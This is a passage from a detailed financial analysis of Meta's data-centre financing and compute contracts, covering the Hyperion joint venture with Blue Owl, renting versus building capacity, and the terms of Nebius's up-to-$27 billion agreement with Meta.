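The March total dates from two weeks after Meta announced the Nebius agreement, so it does not show Meta's position at the time of the announcement. It probably includes the $12 billion of dedicated capacity from Nebius, and perhaps another CoreWeave order for about $21 billion, which Boardroom Alpha (2026) dates to 31 March. Together, these would explain less than a third of the quarter's $107 billion increase.

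### Hyperion and its outside financing

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, in northeast Louisiana. By December 2025, one year into construction, Meta had three general contractors working on a site with four million square feet of buildings and had signed contracts worth more than $875 million with Louisiana businesses, according to Meta's *One Year In* (2025).

Meta owns 20% of the campus. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, own the other 80% through a joint venture formed with Meta in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). The two sides agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers the buildings and long-lasting equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not the AI chips.

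Meta contributed the land and unfinished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds paid about $7 billion into the venture. Meta then took out roughly $3 billion in cash, an amount it later reported as $2.55 billion in its annual report. The Blue Owl funds raised part of their money by selling debt to the large bond investor Pimco and a few others.

Meta will manage the construction and then lease the whole campus. The leases start in 2029 and initially last four years, with options to extend them to 20 years in total. Meta (2026) puts the payments for the initial terms at $12.31 billion, less than half of what the campus will cost. If investors had relied only on the leases, they would have faced a large risk that Meta might leave after four years.

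Meta removed most of that risk by guaranteeing the value of the campus for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease, and certain other conditions apply, it must pay the difference if the property is then worth less than a guaranteed amount. The guaranteed amounts start at about $28 billion for the whole campus and fall over time. For example, if the total had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left, and the campus was then worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion.

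Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders for the debt, which then totaled $26 billion.

The venture's debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a company includes such a venture in its accounts if it both controls the decisions that most affect the venture's economic performance and stands to gain or lose substantially from it. Meta judged that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants or selling the buildings, and that it does not control those decisions. InvestSkill reports that Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, listed this as a critical audit matter because the judgment was especially hard to check. The label does not mean that the auditor disagreed.

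Meta will have to record a liability for its lease payments once the leases begin. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* describes deals like this as producing debt that will never officially appear on technology companies' balance sheets, which is right about the venture's own borrowing but not about the lease payments. Meta disclosed that the most it could lose was $45.95 billion at the end of 2025, including the lease payments, the full guarantee, its existing stake and about $3.8 billion that it still has to invest. It would lose all of this only if it had to pay out the full guarantee, which it does not consider probable.

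Hyperion's financing is easy to confuse with the Nebius agreement because both come to about $27 billion. The Hyperion figure is a construction cost, while the Nebius figure is the most Meta could pay in fees for working machines, including chips. Nebius has to raise the money for its own equipment, and the Hyperion guarantee doesn't cover Nebius's lenders.

The $27 billion figure for Hyperion doesn't include chips. If chips were about 80% of the total cost, as Volozh estimated for Nebius, they would add more than $100 billion. Hyperion's proportions may differ, but Meta clearly has to pay for far more than its share of the buildings.

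In March 2026 Meta approved plans to put another $1.48 billion of data-centre assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, into a joint development with an outside partner within a year.

### Renting and building compared

Renting took only months when the supplier already had most of a data centre ready, as with the November order. Meta broke ground on a one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, in February 2026 and expected to open it roughly two years later, at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). Hyperion's leases begin about four years after construction started.

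The advantage shrinks when the supplier also has to build. Under the March agreement, Meta will wait most of a year for the first machines and longer for the rest. This is still faster than starting a new campus in Indiana, but Meta now depends on Nebius's builders, electricity suppliers and lenders.

A company that builds its own data centres also has to pay for them long before it can use them. At the end of 2025 Meta had $50.5 billion in construction in progress, mostly data centres, servers and network equipment not yet in use. The Indiana campus will cost more than $10 billion. Renting a gigawatt at Nebius's 2026 average of $12 million per megawatt would cost about $12 billion a year, but the fees would mostly start after delivery. Over five years the fees would total about $60 billion, so a long rental only postpones the spending.

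Some supply agreements tie up cash early. Many Nebius customers prepay, and at the end of March 2026 Meta held $5 billion in cash restricted under a multi-year purchase agreement with a supplier it did not name. US tax law made building somewhat cheaper. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expected new rules to reduce the company's cash taxes substantially in 2026 because of its heavy investment in infrastructure and research.

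Meta accounts for buying and renting capacity very differently. When it buys servers, it records the full price as capital expenditure immediately but deducts the cost from profit gradually through depreciation, over 5.5 years for most servers. A $1.1 billion cluster would therefore add its full price to capital expenditure in the first year and $200 million to expenses in each full year of use.

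If Meta rents the cluster as a cloud service, it records the fees as an expense as it receives the service, not as capital expenditure. Fees for later years appear only as contractual commitments in the notes to its accounts. Meta's 2026 forecast of $162–169 billion in total expenses therefore includes cloud fees, but its forecast of $115–135 billion in capital expenditure does not. The capital expenditure forecast alone understates how much computing capacity Meta is paying for.

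Renting may not be easier to stop than building. A reservation usually binds the customer for its full term, and Meta's order with CoreWeave runs for more than six years. The flexibility Li described comes mainly from being able to decide later, and in smaller amounts, how much to rent, rather than from being able to cancel. The option to enlarge the CoreWeave order also gives Meta more freedom to grow than to shrink.

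A data center builder can pause at several points, such as keeping the land without starting construction, or finishing the building but delaying the purchase of chips. If chips are 80% of the cost, pausing before buying them avoids most of the spending. Once the builder has bought them, it has to use them, sell them or rent them out.

Meta can leave Hyperion after four years of a 20-year lease, but the guarantee makes leaving expensive if the data centres have lost value. That is also when Meta would be most likely to want to leave, because a collapse in demand for AI computing would reduce both its own needs and the price of the campus. Leaving would be much cheaper if Meta's plans changed while other companies still wanted data centres.

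### How much Meta depended on neoclouds

The contracts with CoreWeave and Nebius cost Meta an average of about $2.9 billion a year. Nebius accounts for $580 million of this and CoreWeave for $2.3 billion, assuming the CoreWeave payments are spread evenly from the signing of the order to its end. Adding Meta's contract with Google brings the total to about $4.5 billion, but Google is a hyperscaler, so that contract is not evidence of dependence on neoclouds. The table compares both totals with Meta's own spending.

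| Meta's own spending | Amount | CoreWeave and Nebius | With Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 4% | 6% |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 (midpoint of forecast) | $125 billion | 2% | 4% |
| Total expenses, 2026 (midpoint of forecast) | $165.5 billion | 2% | 3% |
| Depreciation of servers and network equipment (first quarter of 2026, annualized) | $17.5 billion | 16% | 26% |

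Comparing the fees with capital expenditure understates the importance of renting, because a year's fees buy only one year of computing, while a year's capital expenditure buys buildings and machines that will last for many years. Depreciation is a better match because it estimates how much of the equipment Meta uses up in a year. However, comparing the fees with depreciation of servers and network equipment overstates the importance of renting, because the fees also cover the supplier's buildings, electricity, staff and profit. The share of Meta's computing that came from the two neoclouds was therefore probably below 16%, even assuming that both were delivering everything Meta had ordered.

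Unannounced contracts could raise these shares. If Oracle's contract were worth the reported $20 billion over five years, it would add $4 billion a year and almost double the total that includes Google. It would not change the neocloud column, because Oracle, like Google, is a large, established cloud company. The dedicated capacity in the March agreement with Nebius would add an average of $2.4 billion a year once all of it is running. This would bring the two neoclouds to about $5.3 billion a year, or about 4% of the midpoint of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure forecast.

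Meta relied on outside clouds for much of the capacity it could add quickly, although neoclouds did not supply most of its computing. Li expected cloud contracts to ease the shortage in 2026 before more of Meta's own facilities opened later in the year. If CoreWeave or Nebius had failed to deliver in the first half of 2026, Meta would have struggled to replace the missing machines in time, and its spending on buildings for 2028 would not have helped.

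## The $12 billion of dedicated capacity agreed in March 2026

On 13 March 2026, Nebius, Inc. and Meta signed an Infrastructure Service Agreement, a framework under which they make separate Orders. Nebius described the terms in four short paragraphs in its Form 6-K of 16 March, to which it attached a press release but not the contract.

### The framework and its Orders

Nebius valued the agreement and its "initial Orders" at up to about $27 billion. The word "initial" suggests that the companies may add more Orders later under the same framework, so Meta's total purchases could exceed that amount.

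Nebius wrote that the companies "will enter into a series of orders", but described the terms of individual Orders as settled. The two sides had evidently agreed on the main terms by 16 March, but it is less clear whether they had signed every Order by then.

Several of the Orders, worth $12 billion in total, are for dedicated capacity, and each runs for five years. Nebius will supply GPU clusters at several locations and deliver them in tranches from early 2027. (One further Order contains Meta's commitment to buy up to $15 billion of unsold capacity.)

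Each dedicated Order also includes storage and connectivity. Storage holds the enormous amounts of data needed to train a large model, along with copies of the partly trained model, which Meta has to save regularly so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. Connectivity links the cluster to outside systems, presumably including Meta's own data centres. Because the $12 billion covers these services too, dividing it by the number of GPUs would overstate what Meta pays for the chips alone.

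Meta's contract is with Nebius, Inc., a subsidiary of the listed company Nebius Group. A parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts unless it has guaranteed them, and Nebius did not disclose whether Nebius Group had given Meta a guarantee. Without one, Meta could struggle to collect compensation if the subsidiary ran out of money.

Nebius named several other provisions without giving details. Representations and warranties are statements that each side vouches for, such as having the authority to sign. An indemnity is one side's promise to cover certain losses the other suffers, such as the cost of a lawsuit by a third party. Limitations of liability cap what either side can recover. The cap could matter a great deal to Meta, because a cluster failure during a training run might cost it far more than a month's fee.

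Nebius also promised a minimum level of service and a discount on the monthly fees if it delivers late. It did not disclose the size of the discount. In a hypothetical case where a tranche costs Meta $50 million a month, Nebius delivers it three months late, and the contract cuts the fee by 10% for the first year, the discount would cost Nebius $60 million. If the Order ends on a fixed date, Nebius would also lose three months of fees, or $150 million. If the five years start only on delivery, Nebius would still earn the $150 million, but three months later than planned.

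A discount is easier on a struggling supplier than a cash penalty because it takes effect only when the customer starts paying, so Nebius would not have to pay Meta while it was still trying to finish the building. But a discount is worth nothing to Meta if Nebius never delivers the cluster, so Meta also needs a right to terminate.

### What Nebius left out

Nebius disclosed less about the dedicated Orders than about its two large contracts of 2025. The table compares the disclosures in the three filings.

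| | Microsoft, September 2025 | Meta, November 2025 | Meta, March 2026, dedicated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | About $17.4 billion | About $2.9 billion | $12 billion |
| Capacity | GPU capacity at Vineland, New Jersey | Two clusters | GPU clusters at several unnamed locations |
| Delivery | Tranches during 2025 and 2026 | December 2025 and February 2026 | Tranches from early 2027, with no final date |
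| Remedy for delay | Liquidated damages | Lower fees | Lower monthly fees |
| Termination for delay | Microsoft can drop a late tranche after a grace period if Nebius has no other capacity to offer | Early termination rights differ between the two tranches | No details |

In March, Nebius also did not disclose the price per megawatt or per GPU, the number of chips, Orders and tranches, or whether Meta would prepay. It had a good commercial reason to withhold the price, since other customers could have used it in negotiations.

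The termination rights are the most serious omission for judging how safe the $12 billion is. Under the 2025 contract with Microsoft, Nebius can lose a tranche it delivers late while the rest of the contract continues. If Meta's Orders work the same way, a problem at one site threatens only that site's share of the revenue, but much more could be at risk if Meta can cancel several Orders over one bad delay. The companies split the purchase into separate Orders, which makes terms like Microsoft's more likely, but Nebius has not confirmed them.

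Nebius disclosed that its Microsoft contract would become binding only once Nebius had secured financing. It mentioned no such condition for the Meta agreement in March 2026. It would probably have disclosed one, as it had six months earlier, so it may well have committed to deliver before raising all the money. That would be riskier for Nebius than the Microsoft contract was, and a better deal for Meta.

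Nebius did not say which country the clusters would be in, and some commentators guessed. In SiliconANGLE's *Nebius secures $27B AI infrastructure commitment from Meta Platforms* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller of Constellation Research said that the contract gives Meta AI capacity inside the European Union, which would help it comply with coming rules on where companies keep and process data. Some of the clusters could be in Europe, where Nebius has its Finnish data centre, but its biggest announced projects are in the United States. In May 2026 Volozh described the new Pennsylvania site as the second gigawatt-scale site Nebius owned in the United States, according to the transcript published by MarketBeat.

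### Yearly revenue and when it arrives

Spread over five years, $12 billion comes to $2.4 billion a year once Nebius has delivered all the capacity. That annual amount is about three-quarters of the $3–3.4 billion in revenue that Nebius forecast for 2026.

None of the dedicated capacity will arrive in 2026, which is probably why Nebius left its forecasts for that year unchanged when it announced the agreement. Two early news reports were misleading about the timing. Reuters' *Nebius signs AI infrastructure deals with Meta worth up to $27 billion* (2026) reported that Nebius would provide the capacity "by 2027", but delivery only begins in early 2027. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Meta would pay "over the next five years", which would end in March 2031 if counted from the announcement. If Meta pays for five years from the delivery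 of each tranche, payments for even the first tranche will continue into early 2032.

This assumes that the five years start on delivery. Nebius did not say when they start for the dedicated Orders. For unsold capacity, it said the period ends five years after it first deploys the machines, and the companies probably used a similar rule for the dedicated clusters. If the term had started in March 2026, Meta would have to pay the $12 billion over about four years of service, or $3 billion a year.

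The revenue in each year also depends on how far apart the tranches are. The next table assumes four equal tranches, each bringing in $50 million a month for 60 months. The first starts on 1 February 2027, and the others follow at intervals of either three or six months. Figures are in millions of dollars. The schedules are illustrative, since Nebius has published neither the number of tranches nor their dates.

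| Year | Tranches three months apart | Tranches six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,300 | 800 |
| 2028 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 2029 to 2031, each year | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 2032 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 2033 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Nebius does not earn the full $2.4 billion in 2027 on either schedule. Anyone who adds that amount to a 2027 forecast is assuming that every cluster is running on January 1.

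Nebius's executives expected some of the money early in 2027. Volozh told investors in May that the machines Nebius was buying for early 2027 would add to revenue in the first half. He named Meta as one of the customers that had already committed to capacity. Korolenko said on the same call that Nebius would add much more capacity in the first half of 2027 than in 2026.

Nebius could receive cash from the agreement before it records the revenue. Boroditsky said in May that customers of all types were prepaying to secure future capacity, "including the hyperscalers". He did not say whether he meant Meta, Microsoft or both, or which contracts the payments were for. Any prepayment from Meta would help Nebius buy chips in 2026, but it would presumably count toward the $12 billion total.

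### How many megawatts $12 billion buys

Dividing $2.4 billion by a yearly price per megawatt gives an estimate of the capacity, but the price is hard to choose because it varies by a factor of two across Nebius's other contracts.

| Price used | Dollars per megawatt per year | Implied capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft contract, if it fills all 300 megawatts planned for Vineland | $11.6 million | 207 megawatts |
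| Nebius's average across its 2026 capacity | $12 million | 200 megawatts |
| Large AI cloud contracts of summer 2026, low end | $20 million | 120 megawatts |
| Large AI cloud contracts of summer 2026, high end | $25 million | 96 megawatts |

The last two rows use the four large AI cloud contracts that Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026. 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the August earnings call, gives their price as $20–25 million per megawatt. It does not state the period, but the range matches the annual revenue Volozh gave for medium-term leases.

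Meta probably pays less than these customers. It signed some months earlier, before Nebius raised prices further, and it reserved a very large amount of capacity for five years. AI cloud customers also pay for more of Nebius's software.

On the other hand, Meta probably pays more per megawatt than Microsoft does, because prices rose between September 2025 and March 2026 and Meta is getting newer chips.

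Nebius's costs also suggest a price somewhat above $12 million per megawatt a year. Nebius calculates that its second-quarter deals pay back in 22 months, which at $20–25 million a year comes to about $37–46 million of revenue per megawatt. If the two figures describe the same deals, new capacity costs Nebius at most about that much per megawatt, and less if it deducted running costs when calculating the payback period. At $12 million a year, Meta would pay $60 million per megawatt over five years, which would have to cover electricity, staff and interest as well as the equipment. Nebius could still make money at that price, but with little room for delays or cost overruns.

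A price between $12 million and $20 million implies 120 to 200 megawatts, which is a reasonable working range. The actual capacity could be higher or lower, partly because companies count megawatts differently. Some count only the power that reaches the computers, and others include cooling.

Dividing Nebius's revenue target by its expected connected power gives a much higher figure for Meta's capacity, but this method underestimates the price per megawatt and so overestimates the capacity, because connected power includes capacity that is not yet earning money. In November 2025 Nebius expected to have between 800 megawatts and 1 gigawatt of connected power at the end of 2026, and its target for annualized run-rate revenue on that date was $7–9 billion. Those figures give $7–11 million per megawatt, and so 210 to 340 megawatts for Meta.

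Even 200 megawatts is only 4% of the 5 gigawatts that Nebius expected to have under contract at the end of 2026, so Nebius could fit all of Meta's dedicated clusters into a small part of its planned sites. Finishing the data centres by early 2027 is harder.

### What a Vera Rubin rack contains

Nebius said in its press release that the dedicated capacity would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, in "one of the first large-scale deployments". It left this out of its summary of the contract in the form itself. It is therefore unclear whether the Orders require these chips or allow Nebius to substitute others if Nvidia is late or releases something better.

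The platform combines Vera, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that prepares data and coordinates the work, with Rubin, a GPU that does most of the calculations. Nvidia's main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack about the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report from the Korean news site iNews24.

Each GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, the sixth generation of high-bandwidth memory, so a full rack has 576 stacks. Each stack consists of memory chips piled on top of one another, which lets the GPU read data much faster than it could from ordinary memory. Speed matters because the GPU has to reread a large part of a language model's parameters for each new piece of text the model produces. If the memory is slow, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

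The 72 GPUs work together as if they were one computer. The largest models do not fit into the memory of a single GPU, so engineers split them across many GPUs, which must constantly exchange results. This exchange is much faster within a rack than between racks. A customer like Meta connects many racks into a cluster for training, but keeps the most frequent exchanges within each rack.

All those processors also produce a lot of heat in a small space, so Nvidia designed the rack for liquid cooling, in which pipes carry coolant to metal plates on the chips. An air-cooled data centre needs new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers before it can house these racks, and its floor has to carry their weight. New buildings have an advantage because Nebius can design them for these racks from the start.

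Nebius has not disclosed how much power its racks will use. If each rack uses 200 to 300 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 120 to 200 megawatts would run 400 to 1,000 racks, or roughly 29,000 to 72,000 GPUs. Meta would then pay about $4 to $9.50 an hour for each GPU, including storage and connectivity. The range is wide because both the price per megawatt and the power per rack are uncertain.

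### Nvidia's claim of ten times the output

According to 박, Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin can generate ten times as many tokens per unit of electricity as its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes and generates.

If the claim holds for a customer's own models, it explains how the price of a megawatt can rise while computing gets cheaper. Suppose a customer pays twice as much per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for Grace Blackwell and gets ten times as many tokens. Each token then costs the customer a fifth of what it did before, and the supplier earns more from its limited electricity. This is another reason to doubt that Meta pays only the $12 million average of Nebius's older fleet.

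The tenfold figure comes from the company that sells the chips, and chip makers naturally choose comparisons that favor their new products. The gain can be much smaller for a different model, or for a customer that wants faster answers for each user rather than the highest total output. The figure also measures token generation, which is done by running a finished model. Training uses the hardware differently, so Meta should not expect the same improvement there. Neither Nebius nor Meta has disclosed how Meta will divide the clusters between training, running models and ranking ads.

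The same progress will eventually make Nebius's racks less valuable. The Orders expire in 2032 or later. If chips have improved by then by even half as much as Nvidia claims they did with Vera Rubin, the old racks will be worth running only if electricity is cheap or newer chips are scarce. Nebius therefore needs to recover nearly all its costs from Meta's fees during the first five years.

### Production and shipping up to December 2026

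When Nebius promised to start in early 2027, Nvidia had not yet shipped the platform in volume, so the schedule depended partly on Nvidia's factories and suppliers. In the summer of 2026 this looked like a real risk, but Nvidia's server suppliers were more confident. *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reports that they said the change of product would be complete in the second quarter and expected an upswing from the third. On 15 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay the new systems (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay, continuing Nvidia's running rebuttal*).

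Huang and the suppliers both had an interest in reassuring customers, but later sales figures supported what they said. In August, as shipments began, Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia met that target. Its data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so Vera Rubin already accounted for almost 19% of it.

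On 1 December Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month to large cloud companies and neoclouds. If these are all NVL72 racks, that is at least 72,000 GPUs a month. Even at the top of the estimate above, Meta's dedicated clusters would need about one month of these shipments. Nebius has to compete with much larger buyers for supply, but it doesn't need an unusually large share.

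Nebius already has some Vera Rubin racks. In November Nvidia named it among the companies where the systems were running, along with CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. The report does not give the number of racks at Nebius or the customer using them, so it does not show that Nebius had started delivering to Meta. But Nebius's engineers could use these racks to learn to install and operate the new system before the first tranche was due.

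At 1,000 racks a month, other companies will have installed thousands of them by the time Meta's first clusters start. Meta will therefore have less of a head start over its competitors than the phrase "one of the first large-scale deployments" suggests, although it fairly described the plan in March 2026. Nebius may also be able to avoid early faults that other operators have already found.

Nvidia is also trying to shorten installation. On 1 December it announced a plan with the manufacturer Foxconn to supply containers that each hold seven Vera Rubin racks, with servers and cooling equipment assembled at the factory. Nvidia said this could cut the time to build a data centre from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site was ready. Nebius has not announced that it will use the containers for Meta, and they would not help at a site still waiting for electricity. With Nvidia's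 racks now shipping in quantity, the sites are more likely than the racks to cause a late start in 2027.

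## Meta's commitment to buy up to $15 billion of unsold capacity

The remaining $15 billion of the agreement's headline value depends on how much capacity Nebius sells to companies other than Meta. Nebius plans to sell the capacity of certain new clusters to its AI cloud customers, and Meta must buy whatever those customers don't. Meta could therefore pay anywhere from nothing to $15 billion.

### The wording of the commitment

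Nebius described the commitment in four sentences of its Form 6-K (*Commercial Agreement with Meta*, 2026). One Order gives Meta "access to any unsold capacity in respect of certain GPU clusters". The contract specifies the clusters, but Nebius has not published the list. Meta has no duty to buy unsold capacity elsewhere in Nebius's network. Its access is also limited to what other customers don't buy, because nothing Nebius has disclosed lets Meta block a sale to them.

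Nebius stated its "current intention" to sell the capacity to other customers of its AI cloud, but that is weaker than a promise. It could sell the capacity to Meta instead without breaking any term it has disclosed.

Meta "is obligated to purchase" any of this capacity that Nebius has not sold to others, for the rest of a five-year period that starts when Nebius first deploys it. Different clusters can therefore have different end dates. For example, if Nebius deploys machines on 1 July 2027 and Meta takes them over on 1 January 2028, Meta pays for four and a half years, until the end of June 2032.

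Because the period starts at deployment, Meta appears to owe nothing for a data centre that Nebius never finishes. The commitment protects Nebius if customers don't buy the capacity, but Nebius still bears the risk that construction runs late or costs too much.

Nebius put the Order's "potential" total value at up to $15 billion, but used neither qualifier for the $12 billion of dedicated capacity.

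### A cluster worth $600 million a year

If one of the listed clusters goes live on 1 July 2027 and its whole capacity rents for $600 million a year, it can earn $3 billion over the five-year period ending on 30 June 2032. This would be a 50-megawatt cluster at the $12 million per megawatt that Nebius averages across its 2026 capacity. The example assumes that Meta pays the same price as other customers, which Nebius has not confirmed.

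Meta pays nothing if other customers take the whole cluster for five years, but it pays $240 million a year, or $1.2 billion in total, if 40% of the cluster stays unsold throughout.

Now suppose other customers rent all the capacity at first, but 40% becomes vacant after two years. Meta would pay $720 million over the remaining three years, but only if its commitment covers capacity that another customer has rented and then given up, which is uncertain. The table shows the results with and without that coverage, in millions of dollars over the five years.

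| What happens | Other customers pay | Meta pays | Nebius receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others take everything | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 40% never sells | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 40% falls vacant after two years, and the duty applies | 2,280 | 720 | 3,000 |
| 40% falls vacant after two years, and the duty does not apply | 2,280 | 0 | 2,280 |
| Nothing sells | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Five clusters like this one would earn $15 billion. If the listed clusters are worth exactly that much at Meta's price, Meta would pay the full amount only if Nebius sold none of their capacity to anyone else from the day each cluster opened. Each month of sales to other customers lowers the maximum Meta could still owe. If other customers filled every cluster for the first two years, that maximum would fall to $9 billion.

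But the clusters may be worth more than $15 billion, in which case Meta has committed to buy only part of their capacity. If they were worth $20 billion and Nebius sold $2 billion of that to other customers, Meta would still pay its maximum of $15 billion, and Nebius would have to absorb the remaining $3 billion.

The commitment is probably larger than the dedicated part in megawatts as well as in dollars. At $12–20 million per megawatt, the range used above for Meta's dedicated clusters, $3 billion a year pays for 150 to 250 megawatts.

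### Why $27 billion is a ceiling

Meta can owe at most about $27 billion under these initial Orders. Only $12 billion of that is firm, meaning Meta has to pay it regardless of demand from other customers, provided Nebius delivers the machines as agreed.

Nebius plans to sell $12 billion of capacity to Meta and the additional capacity to other customers, with Meta committed to buying up to $15 billion of whatever they leave unsold. SiliconANGLE's March headline that Nebius had secured a $27 billion "commitment" from Meta is therefore right in a narrow sense, but most readers would take it to mean $27 billion of sales to Meta. Bloomberg reported more carefully that Meta would pay "as much as" $27 billion and that Nebius was building the additional capacity for third parties.

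Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, told investors in May that the company should take in more than $27 billion if the market stayed strong, according to MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He added Meta's payments for dedicated capacity to what other customers might pay for the listed clusters, possibly at higher prices than Meta's. This was a market forecast, since Nebius had not yet signed all those customers, and the contract does not guarantee any revenue above $27 billion.

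Nebius seems to include at least part of the $15 billion when it totals its contracts. In August its finance chief, Alonso, spoke of more than $40 billion in commitments from companies with strong credit ratings, according to the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The Microsoft contract, Meta's 2025 order and the dedicated capacity add up to about $32 billion. Unless Nebius has another large contract that it hasn't announced, it can reach $40 billion only by counting money that Meta may never have to pay. (Lenders need not count it the same way.)

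### Why it is not Meta's option

Meta must buy the additional capacity if it goes unsold, although Parameter (2026) reported that the agreement gives Meta "the option to acquire" it, along with priority purchasing rights.

Microsoft can choose whether to buy about $2 billion more in services from Nebius. Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025) states that Microsoft "may also acquire" these services, so it can decline if it finds something cheaper elsewhere.

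An option would give Meta the same freedom. It could buy from Nebius when the contract price was below the market price and buy elsewhere when it was above. Under the actual terms, Meta is likely to get the capacity when demand is weak and lose it to other customers when demand is strong. Parameter's mention of priority has some basis, because Meta does have access to the unsold capacity, but this access adds little because Meta is already obliged to buy it.

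Miami Herald's *Nebius CEO raised its 2026 capex guidance* (2026) also uses the word "option", but correctly explains that Nebius chooses and Meta must buy the capacity that is left. Boroditsky likewise said in May that Nebius could "at our discretion" allocate the capacity to Meta or sell it to cloud customers, and that Meta had to buy it "at our option".

MBI Deep Dives' *The Honeymoon Phase of Capacity* (2026) argues that Meta has in effect given Nebius a put option, or a right to sell at a set price, on $15 billion of capacity. This is a good description if Meta's price is fixed in advance and Nebius can choose between buyers. Nebius has not confirmed either condition in the terms it published.

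Nebius would also have to use such a right carefully, because Meta buys leftover capacity for the remainder of the five years. Nebius probably can't sell Meta a cluster during a bad quarter and take it back when prices recover. Suppose Nebius sells Meta 40% of the example cluster in July 2029 for $240 million a year. If market prices are 50% higher a year later, other customers would pay $360 million a year for the same machines, and Nebius would forgo $120 million in each of the last two years. Nebius may have negotiated a right to take capacity back, but it has not disclosed one.

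### Price, effort, vacancies and notice

Nebius has not disclosed what Meta would pay for the capacity. An investor asked in May whether Meta was guaranteeing the $15 billion "with a set attractive margin". Boroditsky replied that cloud customers might pay more than Meta. This suggests he had a contract price in mind, but he gave no figure.

If Meta's price were 25% below what others pay, Meta would pay $900 million instead of $1.2 billion for the 40% of capacity that other customers didn't buy, leaving Nebius $300 million short. If Meta paid the market price at the time, the commitment would keep the machines rented but would not protect Nebius from falling prices.

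It is also unclear how hard Nebius must try to sell the capacity before turning to Meta. This would matter most if customers still wanted the capacity but at a lower price. Suppose prices fall by 30%, and another customer offers $168 million a year for the 40% that Meta would have to take for $240 million. If Nebius can refuse the offer, it will prefer to sell to Meta. If it has to accept reasonable offers, it gets $168 million and Meta pays nothing.

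Boroditsky's "at our discretion" suggests that Nebius can refuse. The published condition also requires only that the capacity be unsold, and doesn't mention how hard Nebius tried to sell it. But he was summarising a long contract for investors. The full contract may protect Meta if Nebius stops looking for customers, which Meta had an obvious reason to request.

Even more money could depend on whether Meta must buy capacity that becomes vacant later. Nebius requires Meta to buy capacity for "the remainder" of the five years, which would fit a customer leaving partway through. Boroditsky also said that Meta's commitment applied during the entire five-year contract. But capacity that someone has rented for two years is not obviously "unsold", and "the remainder" could just mean the time left after Nebius has spent a few months looking for its first customer. The wording and Boroditsky's explanation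 make it somewhat more likely that Meta must cover later vacancies, but they don't settle the question.

Nebius's medium-term cloud contracts usually last one to three years, so it matters whether Meta's duty to buy continues after another customer leaves. If Nebius rented the 50-megawatt cluster for three years at $22.5 million per megawatt a year, the middle of its price range in summer 2026, it would earn about $3.4 billion. That is more than the $3 billion Meta would pay over five years at $12 million per megawatt a year. When the customer left in mid-2030, Nebius would have three-year-old chips to rent out. If Meta's duty were still in force, Nebius could count on another $1.2 billion for the last two years; otherwise, it would have to accept the market price.

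Nebius has not said how much notice it must give Meta either. Meta's engineers have to move data and prepare work for the machines before they can make good use of a large cluster. A long notice period would help Meta plan, but Nebius would have to stop looking for other customers sooner. If Meta's payments began only after a three-month notice period, and 40% of the example cluster sat unused during that time, Nebius would lose $60 million.

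Nebius has not disclosed whether a three-month rental counts as a sale, or what happens if a customer signs a contract and then stops paying. It could also use some of the machines itself, for instance for its Token Factory service. It is unclear whether Meta can reject a cluster that opens very late.

### What Nebius gains and gives up

A neocloud that signs customers before it builds has safe revenue, but it must agree on a price a year or more before the machines start running. If it builds first, it can charge the market price when the machines are ready, but it may have spent billions of dollars on chips that nobody wants to rent.

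Meta's commitment makes it less risky for Nebius to order chips for a listed cluster before signing any cloud customers, because Meta will buy the capacity Nebius fails to sell. It also makes it easier for Nebius to follow Volozh's rule of buying GPUs only for demand that is under contract or clearly visible. Demand for the cluster is under contract with Meta, although Nebius hopes to sell the capacity to other customers.

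By August 2026 Nebius was deliberately selling capacity closer to deployment. Volozh said its model was to build capacity in advance without selling it in advance, and Boroditsky said selling later had improved prices.

Nebius is holding back 2027 capacity that it could have sold for $20–25 million per megawatt, betting that prices will stay high. Meta's commitment limits Nebius's potential losses on the listed clusters, though perhaps not by much. If Meta pays $12 million per megawatt, Nebius would get only about half the price it turned down. Nebius hasn't said how much of its 2027 capacity is in the listed clusters, and the rest would have no such protection.

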